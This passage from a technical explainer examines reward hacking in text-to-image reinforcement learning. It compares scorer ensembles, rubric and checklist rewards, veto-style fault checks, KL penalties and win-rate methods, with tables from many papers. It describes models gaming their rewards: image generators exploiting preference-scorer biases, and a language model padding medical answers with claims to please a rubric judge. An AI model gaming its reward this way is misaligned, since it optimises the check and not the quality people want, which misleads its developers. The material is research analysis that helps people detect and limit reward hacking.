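Developers can also combine a scorer with others that don't share its faults, rather than fixing those faults. An image that exploits PickScore may still get a low score from ImageReward, or from a model that detects only warped limbs. How much this helps depends on how developers combine the scores and whether the scorers make different mistakes.

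### Three rules that choose three different images

Several scorers used together form an ensemble. If k scorers give an image the scores r₁ to r_k, the usual ways to combine them are:

- the weighted mean, Σ wᵢrᵢ, with weights that add up to 1
- the lowest score, min rᵢ
- the mean minus a multiple of the spread, m − λv, where m is the mean, v is the variance of the k scores, and λ sets the price of disagreement

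Developers need to put scores from different reward models on a common scale before combining them. Otherwise, a method that takes the lowest score would nearly always use ImageReward's, because its values are far below PickScore's. Developers usually subtract each model's mean score and divide by the standard deviation, or replace the scores with ranks.

Suppose three rescaled scorers rate three images for one prompt, and λ is 0.5.

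| Image | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.6 | 0.93 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.30 | 0.9 | 1.26 |

The mean picks A because of one very high score. The lowest-score rule picks B. The third rule picks C, but it would pick A if λ were below 0.19 and B if λ were above 3.75.

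If scorer 1 has overrated A, the mean has fallen for the error and the other two rules have avoided it. But scorer 1 may be the only one that noticed how well A fits the prompt, in which case the cautious rules have thrown away the best image. The lowest-score rule also passes on every unfairly low score. With HPSv3 in the ensemble, an angry face that the user asked for could lose to a smiling one however highly the other scorers rated it. (Disagreement has another use in *GARDO* (2025), which switches on a KL penalty for images that the scorers disagree about.)

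### Why the scorers need different errors

Write each score as the image's true quality q, plus an error s that all the scorers share, plus an error eᵢ of the scorer's own. The mean of k scores is then

q + s + (e₁ + … + e_k)/k

Averaging shrinks the last term but leaves s untouched. If every scorer's total error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the mean's error has variance

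σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

In the bell-curve case, where error is unrelated to quality, half of any gain in score is a true gain in quality if a single scorer's errors vary as much as quality does. Averaging three such scorers with independent errors raises that share to 75%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the share is 58%, and adding more scorers cannot raise it above 62.5%.

The cautious rules don't correct errors that the scorers share, either. An oversaturated image D, added to the example with scores of 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6, would have the highest mean, the highest minimum and almost no spread, so all three rules would choose it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error shared by language-model judges moves the ensemble's mean without causing disagreement. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that enlarging an ensemble of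 unbiased scorers brings the trained model closer to the one that the true reward would produce, but that if the scorers share a bias, the model converges just as reliably on the one that the biased average would produce.

Networks trained in similar ways tend to share errors. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights with networks that also differed in training method or data, and found that errors became less correlated as the training diverged. More accurate scorers won't necessarily make more independent errors, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that this was more common among more accurate models.

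Preference scorers for images often share base models and similar training data. PickScore and HPSv2 both start from the same version of CLIP and were trained mainly on people's choices between images from the Stable Diffusion era. Many newer scorers and judges start from Alibaba's Qwen family of vision-language models. Even scorers with unrelated backbones can share the biases of the people whose choices they were trained on.

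### Ensembles in language-model training

The first systematic tests used text. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues reused Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large gold model stands in for people. They trained five small scorers on the same comparisons, varying only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators.

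For best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped ones. Using the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, showed no over-optimisation, but the plain mean did over-optimise when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance-penalised rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single scorer needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

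Randomly flipped labels are close to the best case for an ensemble because they don't push the scorers in any consistent direction, so much of the resulting error differs from one scorer to the next. But if annotators consistently favoured saturated colours, all five scorers would learn to favour them too.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested more varied ensembles. Ensembles of separately pretrained scorers generalised better than ensembles whose scorers differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds outperformed single scorers. Some reward hacking remained in every case because all the scorers in an ensemble had similar error patterns.

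### Ensembles of image scorers

In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested nine scorers on inpainting, the task of filling in a masked part of an image. For each prompt they generated 16 candidates, had a scorer pick the best and the worst, and trained the image model to favour the best over the worst. Their ensemble picked the pair by average rank across all the scorers. GPT-4 then rated the trained models' images on two benchmarks.

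| Scorer that picked the pairs | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

Counting the scorers not shown in the table, the ensemble came second in the first three columns and sixth in the last. PickScore suited BrushNet, and HPSv2 suited FLUX.1 Fill. The ensemble is a good choice for someone who doesn't know which scorer suits their image model. However, the differences for FLUX.1 Fill are small, given that training on randomly chosen pairs changed GPT-4's ratings by up to 0.4 points.

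Shen and colleagues also found signs of a shared bias. As they trained on more HPSv2-selected data, ratings from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION predictor improved, while GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages. If GPT-4 was right, a team that checked its HPSv2 run against the other three scorers would have missed the decline.

Yet in the example images, training on HPSv2 gave bright, busy, vivid pictures, while training on PickScore gave dimmer, plainer, more muted ones. Scorers with the same backbone can therefore have opposite biases, and averaging these two could cancel part of each. Volunteers preferred the ensemble-trained models to several older inpainting models, but they did not compare them with models trained on a single scorer.

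That experiment applied only mild optimization pressure because it trained on a fixed set of pairs, each chosen from 16 candidates. Ban and colleagues tested an ensemble under reinforcement learning, where the image model keeps generating new images for the scorers to rate. They rescaled the scores from PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward to comparable sizes and added them. An AI judge then compared each trained model with the untrained one on 1,000 prompts.

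| Training score | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, wins % | FLUX.1-dev, wins % |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 52.2 | 60.8 |
| HPSv3 | 32.9 | 50.7 |
| ImageReward | 32.8 | not given |
| All four scorers | 38.2 | 51.0 |

On Stable Diffusion, the ensemble did better than two of its four scorers but worse than PickScore, which shows that adding more preference scorers can be worse than using the best one alone. Ban and colleagues conclude that the ensemble amplifies an aesthetic bias that the four scorers share. The figures don't quite support "amplifies", because simply averaging good and bad training signals would be expected to produce a similar result.

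Combining scorers works better when they measure different things. Hong and colleagues found that the larger Janus-Pro did better on WISE after training on HPSv2 and the object detector Grounding DINO together than after training on either score alone. The images still had artifacts, which neither score reliably penalises.

### When one score drowns out another

A weighted sum also has a practical problem in group-relative training. If one score has a standard deviation of 0.10 within a group of images and another has 0.01, equal weights give the first score ten times as much influence on which images training favours, even if the developer wanted both to count equally.

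One remedy, group-decoupled normalisation, standardises each score within the group before adding:

A_i = Σ w_j · (r_ij − mean_j) / (standard deviation_j)

Here r_ij is the score that scorer j gives image i. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) compared this kind of normalisation with retuning the weights, using PickScore together with rewards for correct text and correct colours. Raising PickScore's weight from 1 to 4, 7 or 10 improved PickScore but lowered the other two scores. Normalising each score separately gave the best text and colour scores of all the versions, and a higher PickScore than setting its weight to 4.

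The overall benefit of normalising each score separately may be small. In Ban and colleagues' test, images from a model trained this way won 51.3% of comparisons with images from a model trained on an ordinary weighted sum, which is too close to 50% to mean much on 1,000 prompts. Separate normalisation also magnifies trivial differences in every score, as group-relative training does when there is only one score.

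Rules that come closer to taking the lowest score have been tested less on images. *PRISM* (2026), which improves images by rewriting the prompt, compared a weighted sum with a reward that penalises the worst dimension. The worst-dimension reward raised the prompt-matching score TIFA from 88.1 to 89.2, but lowered PickScore from 22.51 to 22.40 and the aesthetic score from 6.31 to 6.28. A hybrid that combined the worst-dimension penalty with a measure of overall closeness to ideal scores reached 91.4 on TIFA, with no loss on the other two.

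### A separate score for artifacts

If existing scorers miss artifacts, a developer can add one that checks only for artifacts. For ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues ask the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains artifacts and use the probability of "no" as the score.

Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to tune the wording of the question. They started with a one-line question about unrealistic artifacts and found the images that the model got wrong. A language model then diagnosed the mistakes and rewrote the question. They kept the versions that best predicted the labels and repeated the process. The final wording includes a list of things to look for, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

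They then added the score to five training set-ups. The last row of the table shows T2I-R1, an existing method that combines four scorers. GPT-4o rated all the images, which the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro model generated for the WISE benchmark.

| Training scores | Total | Total with ArtifactReward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetic | Aesthetic with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
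| HPSv2 | 0.451 | 0.488 | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.469 | 0.494 | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.485 | 0.512 | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.516 | 0.523 | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.516 | 0.535 | 0.593 | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.600 |

Realism rose in every row and accounts for almost all of the improvement in the HPSv2 total. The aesthetic rating fell in four of the five rows, most steeply where HPSv2 was one of the scorers. This drop may not be a loss, because part of what HPSv2 training adds is oversaturated colour, and the aesthetic rating of 0.582 is still above the untrained model's 0.553. Whether HPSv2 with Grounding DINO does better overall depends on how WISE weights its three ratings. With equal weights, the average would fall from 0.574 to 0.571.

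The T2I-R1 row is the most interesting because adding a fifth scorer to its existing four still raised realism. What the new scorer measured seems to matter more than the number of scorers.

### Whether a check can be hacked

ArtifactReward is itself a neural network, so training can exploit its errors too. It preferred the faulty image in 39 of 202 test pairs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines hacking as training that raises the bias. An image model could also raise ArtifactReward's score without exploiting an error or getting better at drawing hands, by hiding them in pockets.

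Hong and colleagues' results don't show whether this happened. Realism ratings from GPT-4o rose and the example images look cleaner, but no human raters counted artifacts in the trained models' output, and GPT-4o may miss the same faults as Qwen.

Language models have clearly learned to exploit checks of this kind during training. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, and a judge model scores an answer by how many it meets. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a medical example in which the rubric-based judge preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria for whether an answer mentioned something, so the model learned to write longer answers packed with claims.

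*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent this by leaving out a random part of the rubric at every training step. It drops criteria with similar meanings together, because any near-duplicate left in would still reward the same trick. A fixed template then earns less reward, but the method can't add criteria that the full rubric lacks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about how well rubrics withstand optimisation.

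### Learning the criteria from human choices

For images, *AutoRubric-T2I* learns a rubric from just 256 human choices, in four steps:

1. A vision-language model looks at a pair of images and the person's choice, explains the choice, and turns the explanation into general criteria.
2. A judge model scores both images on each criterion, using the probability of "yes".
3. A regression finds the weights that best predict the human choices, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.
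4. The vision-language model examines the pairs that the rubric still gets wrong and proposes new criteria, and the process returns to step 2.

The final reward is the weighted sum of the "yes" probabilities. It includes only criteria with positive weights, so meeting a criterion never lowers the reward. The table shows the results of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on different rewards and testing it on two benchmarks, each with short and long prompts.

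| Reward | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Rubric learned from HPSv3's data | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| Rubric learned from PickScore's data | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

The rubrics beat the scorers in every comparison. But both benchmarks mostly test whether an image follows its prompt, where explicit criteria should have the greatest advantage. Much of the gain also came from just asking a vision-language model explicit questions. AutoRule, an older rubric method with the same judge, scored 69.1, 67.2, 62.1 and 66.3 on HPSv3's data, within 2.5 points of the learned rubric in every column.

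Thirty people then chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the rubric-trained model's image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The paper's 95% interval, 40.7% to 48.9%, is about what 600 independent choices would give. The real uncertainty is larger because the choices share only 20 prompts and so aren't independent.

### A checklist for each prompt

AutoRubric-T2I applies the same criteria to every image, whereas Ban and colleagues use a new checklist for each prompt. Gemini 3 Pro creates the checklist by splitting the prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average, and records which questions depend on others. If the answer to a question is no, every question that depends on it also counts as no. The reward is the share of questions answered yes.

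An image generated for the prompt "a red cat sitting on a blue chair" might show a red cushion on a blue chair. A simple checklist might give it four points out of five, for something red, a chair, the chair's colour and something sitting on it. With dependencies, the questions about the cat's colour and position also fail because there is no cat, so the image gets two out of five.

The judge used during training is a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. It agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions. This agreement rate is far higher than any preference scorer's accuracy, partly because "is there a chair?" is easier to answer than "which image is better?".

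Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on only a preference score or only a checklist score did not improve the other. Training on HPSv3 alone raised HPSv3 by 33% but lowered the checklist score by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 8% but did not improve HPSv3 or PickScore. On FLUX.1-dev, training on the checklist and PickScore together raised PickScore by 3.5% and the checklist score by 10.5%, compared with a 6.8% checklist gain from training on the checklist alone.

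These same scores were used in training, so the human votes matter more. People cast 1,899 votes comparing images from the combined run on Stable Diffusion with images from six other models.

| Compared with | Combined run preferred, % |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 |
| PickScore only | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 only | 63.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own best images | 64.9 |
| Four preference scorers together | 70.2 |
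| ImageReward only | 95.5 |

The improvement over the untrained model is real but modest. The votes also support the AI judge's finding that the four-scorer ensemble was a poor choice, since it lost to the combined run by a wider margin than PickScore or HPSv3 alone did.

Removing the dependencies between questions hurt the checklist most. Images from that version won only 45.8% of comparisons against the full method. Replacing the prompt-specific questions with 15 general ones lowered the win rate by 3.4 points. Replacing PickScore with a checklist about beauty lowered it by 1.7 points, which is within sampling error, and took about ten times as much computation.

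### Arena's combined reward

In October 2026, a team at Arena, with two of the same researchers from the University of California, Los Angeles, published the most complete test of this approach. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* trains FLUX.2-dev on a four-part reward. It trains Ideogram-4 on the first three parts plus a reward for rendering text correctly.

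The first part is a preference score from either PickScore or Arena's own scorer, which the team trained on about 5 million votes after removing careless voters and poor prompts. During training, they varied each image's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5%, shifted its hue slightly, and added noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3/255. This should make the scorer less sensitive to small changes in colour and grain. However, reward training can shift colours by much more than 5%, and the team didn't train a scorer without these image variations, so their effect is unknown.

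The second part, the faithfulness checklist from Ban and colleagues, has the same weakness as the medical rubric because it rewards the presence of requested items. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The model trained on the checklist also put a solid wooden horse on the table, which makes a toy easier for the judge to recognise.

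The third part therefore rewards the absence of things the user didn't ask for. It applies only when a language model has classified the prompt as strict, such as a prompt for a logo on a plain background. Of 10,000 training prompts, 3,140 were classified this way. A prompt for a country road in an Impressionist style is not strict, because adding flowers is a legitimate choice.

The fourth part checks for the two faults that the team had found in its first trained model, garbled text and a drift towards photographs. For the first fault, a judge looks at the image alone. For the second, it compares the image with one from the untrained model, in both orders, and asks which looks more photographic. If either check finds a fault, it cancels any positive preference score:

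safeguarded score = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the standardised preference score, and v is 1 if a check found a fault and 0 otherwise. If an image has garbled text, a score of +1.2 drops to 0, but a score of −0.4 doesn't change. Passing the checks adds nothing to an image's score, so the generator can't earn extra reward by learning to satisfy them.

The team standardised the preference, faithfulness and absence scores separately over each training batch and added them with equal weights. Finally, they averaged the changes to the model's weights from two training runs, one with the fault checks and one without. The table shows how often the trained FLUX.2-dev beat the untrained model on 1,000 prompts.

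| Reward | Arena scorer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, % | Arena scorer, GPT-5.4, % | PickScore, Gemini 3.5 Flash, % | PickScore, GPT-5.4, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| With faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| With faithfulness and absence | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| With all four parts | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

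Faithfulness made the largest difference overall. The fault checks barely changed the win rate, which fell slightly in three columns and rose slightly in the fourth. But they changed where the model won, with clean text accounting for 9% of its wins instead of 3%. The model with checks clearly lost on 234 prompts and the model without them on 204, but only 92 prompts were common to both, which helps explain why averaging the two models worked. Averaging two checkpoints from a single run gave win rates of only 64.4% with the Arena scorer and 56.1% with PickScore, as judged by Gemini.

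The results depended heavily on how the checks entered the reward. When the team added them as an ordinary reward for passing, the win rate judged by Gemini fell from 63.5% to 52.6% with the Arena scorer and from 57.1% to 41.9% with PickScore. The drop was similar with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The team attributes it to the image model starting to optimise the checks themselves. The added reward also had as much weight as the preference score, so a smaller weight might have done less harm. ArtifactReward is an added reward of this kind, so testing it as a veto would be worthwhile.

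Applying the checks only to suitable prompts also mattered. With the Arena scorer, the win rate was 55.9% when the fault checks were applied to every prompt and 60.5% when the absence questions were applied to every prompt. Training the preference scorer on more votes improved it, but with diminishing returns. The win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with about 5.6 million.

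All these figures come from one random seed and from the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, which weren't used to choose checkpoints, the averaged model still won 60.1% of the time. The gain from the absence questions nearly disappeared there, as they raised the win rate only from 55.6% to 56.3%.

Live votes on Arena's leaderboard give better evidence, because voters compared the images without knowing which model made each one. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 to 1190 with the first three parts of the reward, and to 1202 with the averaged model. The total gain of 69 points corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original model. Ideogram-4 rose from 1204 to 1224, which corresponds to winning about 53%, and became the highest-rated open model. Its gain is only a little larger than the new score's 13-point margin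 of error.

So a combined reward can improve strong image models according to human voters, whereas a preference score alone failed to do so according to AI judges. The votes don't reveal which part of the reward caused the improvement, because only the combined versions went on the leaderboard. The preference scorer and the judge behind the other three parts also start from the same Qwen model, so they may miss the same faults. The team developed both fault checks by inspecting 205 failures by hand. The reward wouldn't penalize a new fault until someone noticed it, wrote a check for it and trained the model again.

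## Experiments in limiting the training instead of the score

Developers can also keep an imperfect score and limit how much they optimize the image model for it. They can stop training early, penalize the model for moving too far from its original version, or give less weight to unreliable score differences.

### Stopping early

The simplest way to limit training is to keep a copy of the image model saved before its images got worse. This requires someone to notice the decline. DDPO and AlignProp relied on people inspecting images during training, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues say is hard to do at scale.

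Early stopping also prevents the model from learning any skill that develops late. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts about the relative position of two objects. The reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. The original model had failed 13 of the test prompts with familiar objects in all 32 attempts. The trained model succeeded on 3% of attempts at those prompts after 26,000 training images and 45% after 78,000. Stopping at the first point would have missed nearly all of this improvement. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one training run and 13 prompts.

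### What a KL penalty preserves and what it costs

A KL penalty lets training continue but makes changes expensive. For a flow model, *Flow-GRPO* calculates the penalty at each denoising step as

c_t · ‖v(x_t) − v_ref(x_t)‖²

Here v and v_ref are the velocities that the trained model and the reference model predict for the same noisy image, and c_t is a weight fixed by the noise level. The reference model therefore has to make a prediction at every penalised step.

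Zhang and Liu compared two public models trained on GenEval, one with a KL penalty and one without. The model with the penalty succeeded on 91% of attempts and the one without it on 92%. However, the model without the penalty gave every image the same pale background and drew nearly identical compositions for each prompt. Training without the penalty lowered the success rate by more than 10 points on ten of 553 prompts, while training with it did so on only one. For "a white sandwich", the success rate was 28% before training, 3% after training without the penalty, and 84% after training with it.

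Results from other methods also favour using some penalty. In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), adding a penalty during GenEval training improved most of the other scores. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a moderate penalty reduced early over-optimisation of PickScore and HPSv2 in a run with several rewards, without lowering any final reward.

The penalty doesn't fully protect variety, however. Zhang and Liu found that even with it, the average distance between images for the same prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Part of that drop is harmless, because failed images differ from one another and the trained model makes fewer of them. When *Flow-GRPO* used PickScore as the reward without a penalty, image quality held up but variety collapsed. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty preserves more variety but lowers prompt matching and preference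 scores.

The main drawback of a penalty is slower learning. *GARDO* trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw the right number of objects, from one to nine. After 2,000 steps, accuracy had risen from 28% to 77% without a penalty, to 56% with a penalty of β = 0.01, and to 41% with β = 0.04.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping for text. *Flow-GRPO* reports a different result for images, where training with a well-chosen penalty takes longer but reaches the same reward as training without one and produces better images. *GARDO* offers some support for this in its tests of DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that doesn't need the probabilities of individual denoising steps. Without a penalty, the model reached 0.94 on GenEval after 400 steps, and its HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 5.66. With a penalty, it reached 0.90 after 1,200 steps and still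 had an HPSv3 score of 10.04. The slightly lower GenEval score is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But the penalised model had scored 11.51 on HPSv3 at step 400, so its images were apparently getting worse as training continued.

The reference model can also be a poor standard, since a penalty for departing from it preserves its mistakes along with its strengths. DDRL, a method described in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), instead penalises the image model for giving low probability to images in a dataset. The quality and variety of that dataset therefore matter more.

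### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO tries to keep the protection of a KL penalty without slowing all of the training. It makes four changes:

1. It ranks every image in a batch by the trained reward, the LAION aesthetic score and ImageReward. An image's flag value is the share of the batch it beats on the trained reward, minus the average share it beats on the other two.
2. It applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest flag values, starting with the top 10%. The percentage rises or falls when the batch's average flag value leaves its recent range.
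3. It replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 training steps at most.
4. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, as measured by the image-recognition network DINOv3.

Suppose an image beats 95% of its batch on the trained reward but only 30% and 40% on the other two scores. Its flag value is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, so it will probably receive the penalty. An image that beats 95% on all three gets a flag value of zero, even if all three scorers overrate it. A plain image that follows the prompt unusually well could also get 0.60, because the aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input. The flag therefore measures disagreement between the scores, which may or may not come from an error in the trained reward.

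The fourth change doesn't alter negative advantages, so a bad image gains nothing by being unusual. The distances are usually well below 1, so this step reduces the reward for good images, most of all for near-duplicates.

The table shows results after 2,000 steps of GenEval training. The uniform penalty used β = 0.01, and GARDO used β = 0.04 on the flagged images.

| Training | GenEval (trained reward) | HPSv3 | PickScore | LAION aesthetic score | ImageReward |
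|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 5.07 | 0.83 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 4.80 | 0.73 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 5.15 | 0.97 |
| GARDO without the variety step | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 5.01 | 0.90 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 5.09 | 0.95 |

GARDO matched the GenEval score of the model trained without a penalty and avoided most of that model's loss in HPSv3. It still scored below the original model on HPSv3 and PickScore. It beat the original on two preference scores, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, but these aren't fully independent checks, because GARDO uses them to flag images and penalises those they rank low. The model trained with the uniform penalty preserved HPSv3 better but learned less of the task.

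GARDO did better with DiffusionNFT, reaching 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3 after only 400 steps. But the average distance between images for the same prompt fell by a third, from about 0.22 to 0.15, despite the variety step.

Resetting the reference model also weakens the protection in long runs. When GARDO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text correctly, the HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 after 600 steps to 9.51 after 1,400, slightly below its starting value, while text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96.

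The rewards used for training here follow rules, such as whether a detector finds the requested objects or whether the lettering is right. They don't measure most of an image's appearance, so an aesthetic score and ImageReward add information. The experiments therefore give only indirect evidence about learned preference scores. The flags may work less well with HPSv2 as the reward, because HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor both seem to favour vivid colours. *GARDO* includes one run of FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, and its example images have fewer unnecessary details than those from Flow-GRPO. The paper presents these results only in charts and pictures, without human ratings.

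### When tiny score differences drive training

Group-relative training also magnifies tiny score differences because it divides by the group's standard deviation, and a penalty doesn't address this weakness. Scores of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283 have a standard deviation of 0.0011, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

This becomes more harmful as images for a prompt grow more alike. Suppose that early in training, real differences in quality contribute a standard deviation of 0.010 to the scores, and scorer errors contribute 0.003. Error then accounts for 8% of the variance. If the real differences shrink to 0.002 while the errors stay the same, error accounts for 69%, but the division keeps the advantages at full size. Random errors partly cancel over many groups, but a consistent error, such as a slight preference for saturated colours, pushes the image model in the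 same direction every time.

How severe the problem is depends on the software. According to *CANDOR* (2026), Flow-GRPO's code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, not the group's. If the batch's standard deviation were 0.02, the four advantages in the example would range only from about −0.07 to 0.07.

One remedy is to drop the division. In *GARDO*'s tests without a KL penalty, this raised the final HPSv3 score from 6.73 to 6.91 for GenEval training and from 8.11 to 8.32 for text training, with almost no loss in the trained reward. Both scores were still well below the original model's 9.70. These rule-based rewards are a weak test, however, because they seldom produce the tiny differences that the division inflates. Dropping the division also changes the reward's weight relative to any KL penalty. In the example, the advantages would become about 900 times smaller, so the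 same β would restrain training far more.

*Pref-GRPO* instead replaces scores with win rates. A judge model called UnifiedReward-Think compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The paper argues that win rates spread the rewards out and so prevent the inflation. But its formula still divides by the standard deviation of the win rates. Four strictly ranked images have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so they again get advantages from −1.34 to 1.34, however slightly the images differ.

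Win rates limit the effect of one extreme score. If the last image in the example scored 0.320 instead of 0.283, its advantage would be 1.73 with ordinary normalisation but would stay at 1.34 with win rates. This helps if the scorer has overrated the image, but it discards useful information if the image really is much better.

*Pref-GRPO* also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates, to separate the effect of win rates from that of the new judge. The table shows the results for FLUX.1-dev on UniGenBench, which tests prompt following, and on two held-out scores.

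| Reward | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

Converting the scores accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84-point gain on UniGenBench, and the new judge accounts for the rest. *Pref-GRPO* nevertheless considers the switch to relative comparisons the main stabilising factor, because it reduced a drift towards unnaturally dark pictures in the example images. The held-out scores can't show whether this is right, because they also rose with HPSv2 training, which produced oversaturated images.

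Comparing pairs also takes longer. With eight images per group, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With 16, it took 22 seconds instead of 5, because the number of pairs rises from 28 to 120. Reversing 10% of the judge's verdicts lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.92, so the method tolerated random mistakes well. But a judge that consistently prefers saturated images would give them high win rates in every group.

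### Training on images made in advance

Calibrated preference optimisation (CaPO) trains a model on a fixed set of images. In *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) had the original model generate 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts, scored the images, and trained the model on pairs chosen from them. The trained model can still learn the scorer's errors on those images, but it can't find new images that the scorer overrates during training.

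CaPO first converts each score into an expected win rate, using the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate the image's chance of beating each of the other images for its prompt:

R(x_i) = average over the other images j of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

With a single scorer, it then pairs the best image with the worst. The training loss is

(R(best) − R(worst) − β · D)²

where D estimates how much the trained model has shifted its preference towards the better image, relative to the original model. Once β · D matches the difference in win rates, the pair stops pushing the model. DPO, an older method for training on pairs, has no such target and keeps rewarding a larger shift.

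Unlike Pref-GRPO, CaPO keeps small score differences small. Four images with Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 give a target difference of only 0.01, while scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 0.71. Raising the last score from 3 to 30 increases the target difference only to 0.87, so one extremely high score has a limited effect.

In one test, Lee, Li and colleagues used CaPO and DPO to train separate copies of Stable Diffusion XL on VILA, an aesthetic score computed without the prompt. They then used VQAScore to compare each trained model with the original on how well the images matched the prompts. The CaPO model won 49.6% of its comparisons, so it lost almost no prompt matching, while the DPO model won 46.4%. CaPO also raised the VILA score slightly more than DPO did.

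Training with CaPO on VILA, VQAScore and the preference scorer MPS together produced a model that beat the original in 79%, 55% and 61% of comparisons judged by those scorers, respectively. In a separate study with 200 prompts and five raters per pair, people preferred CaPO's images to those of the original Stable Diffusion XL 54.5% of the time, and to those of a model trained with DPO on human choices 52.0% of the time. The second figure is too close to 50% to show a difference. The human results suggest a modest improvement, far smaller than one would expect from the VILA result.

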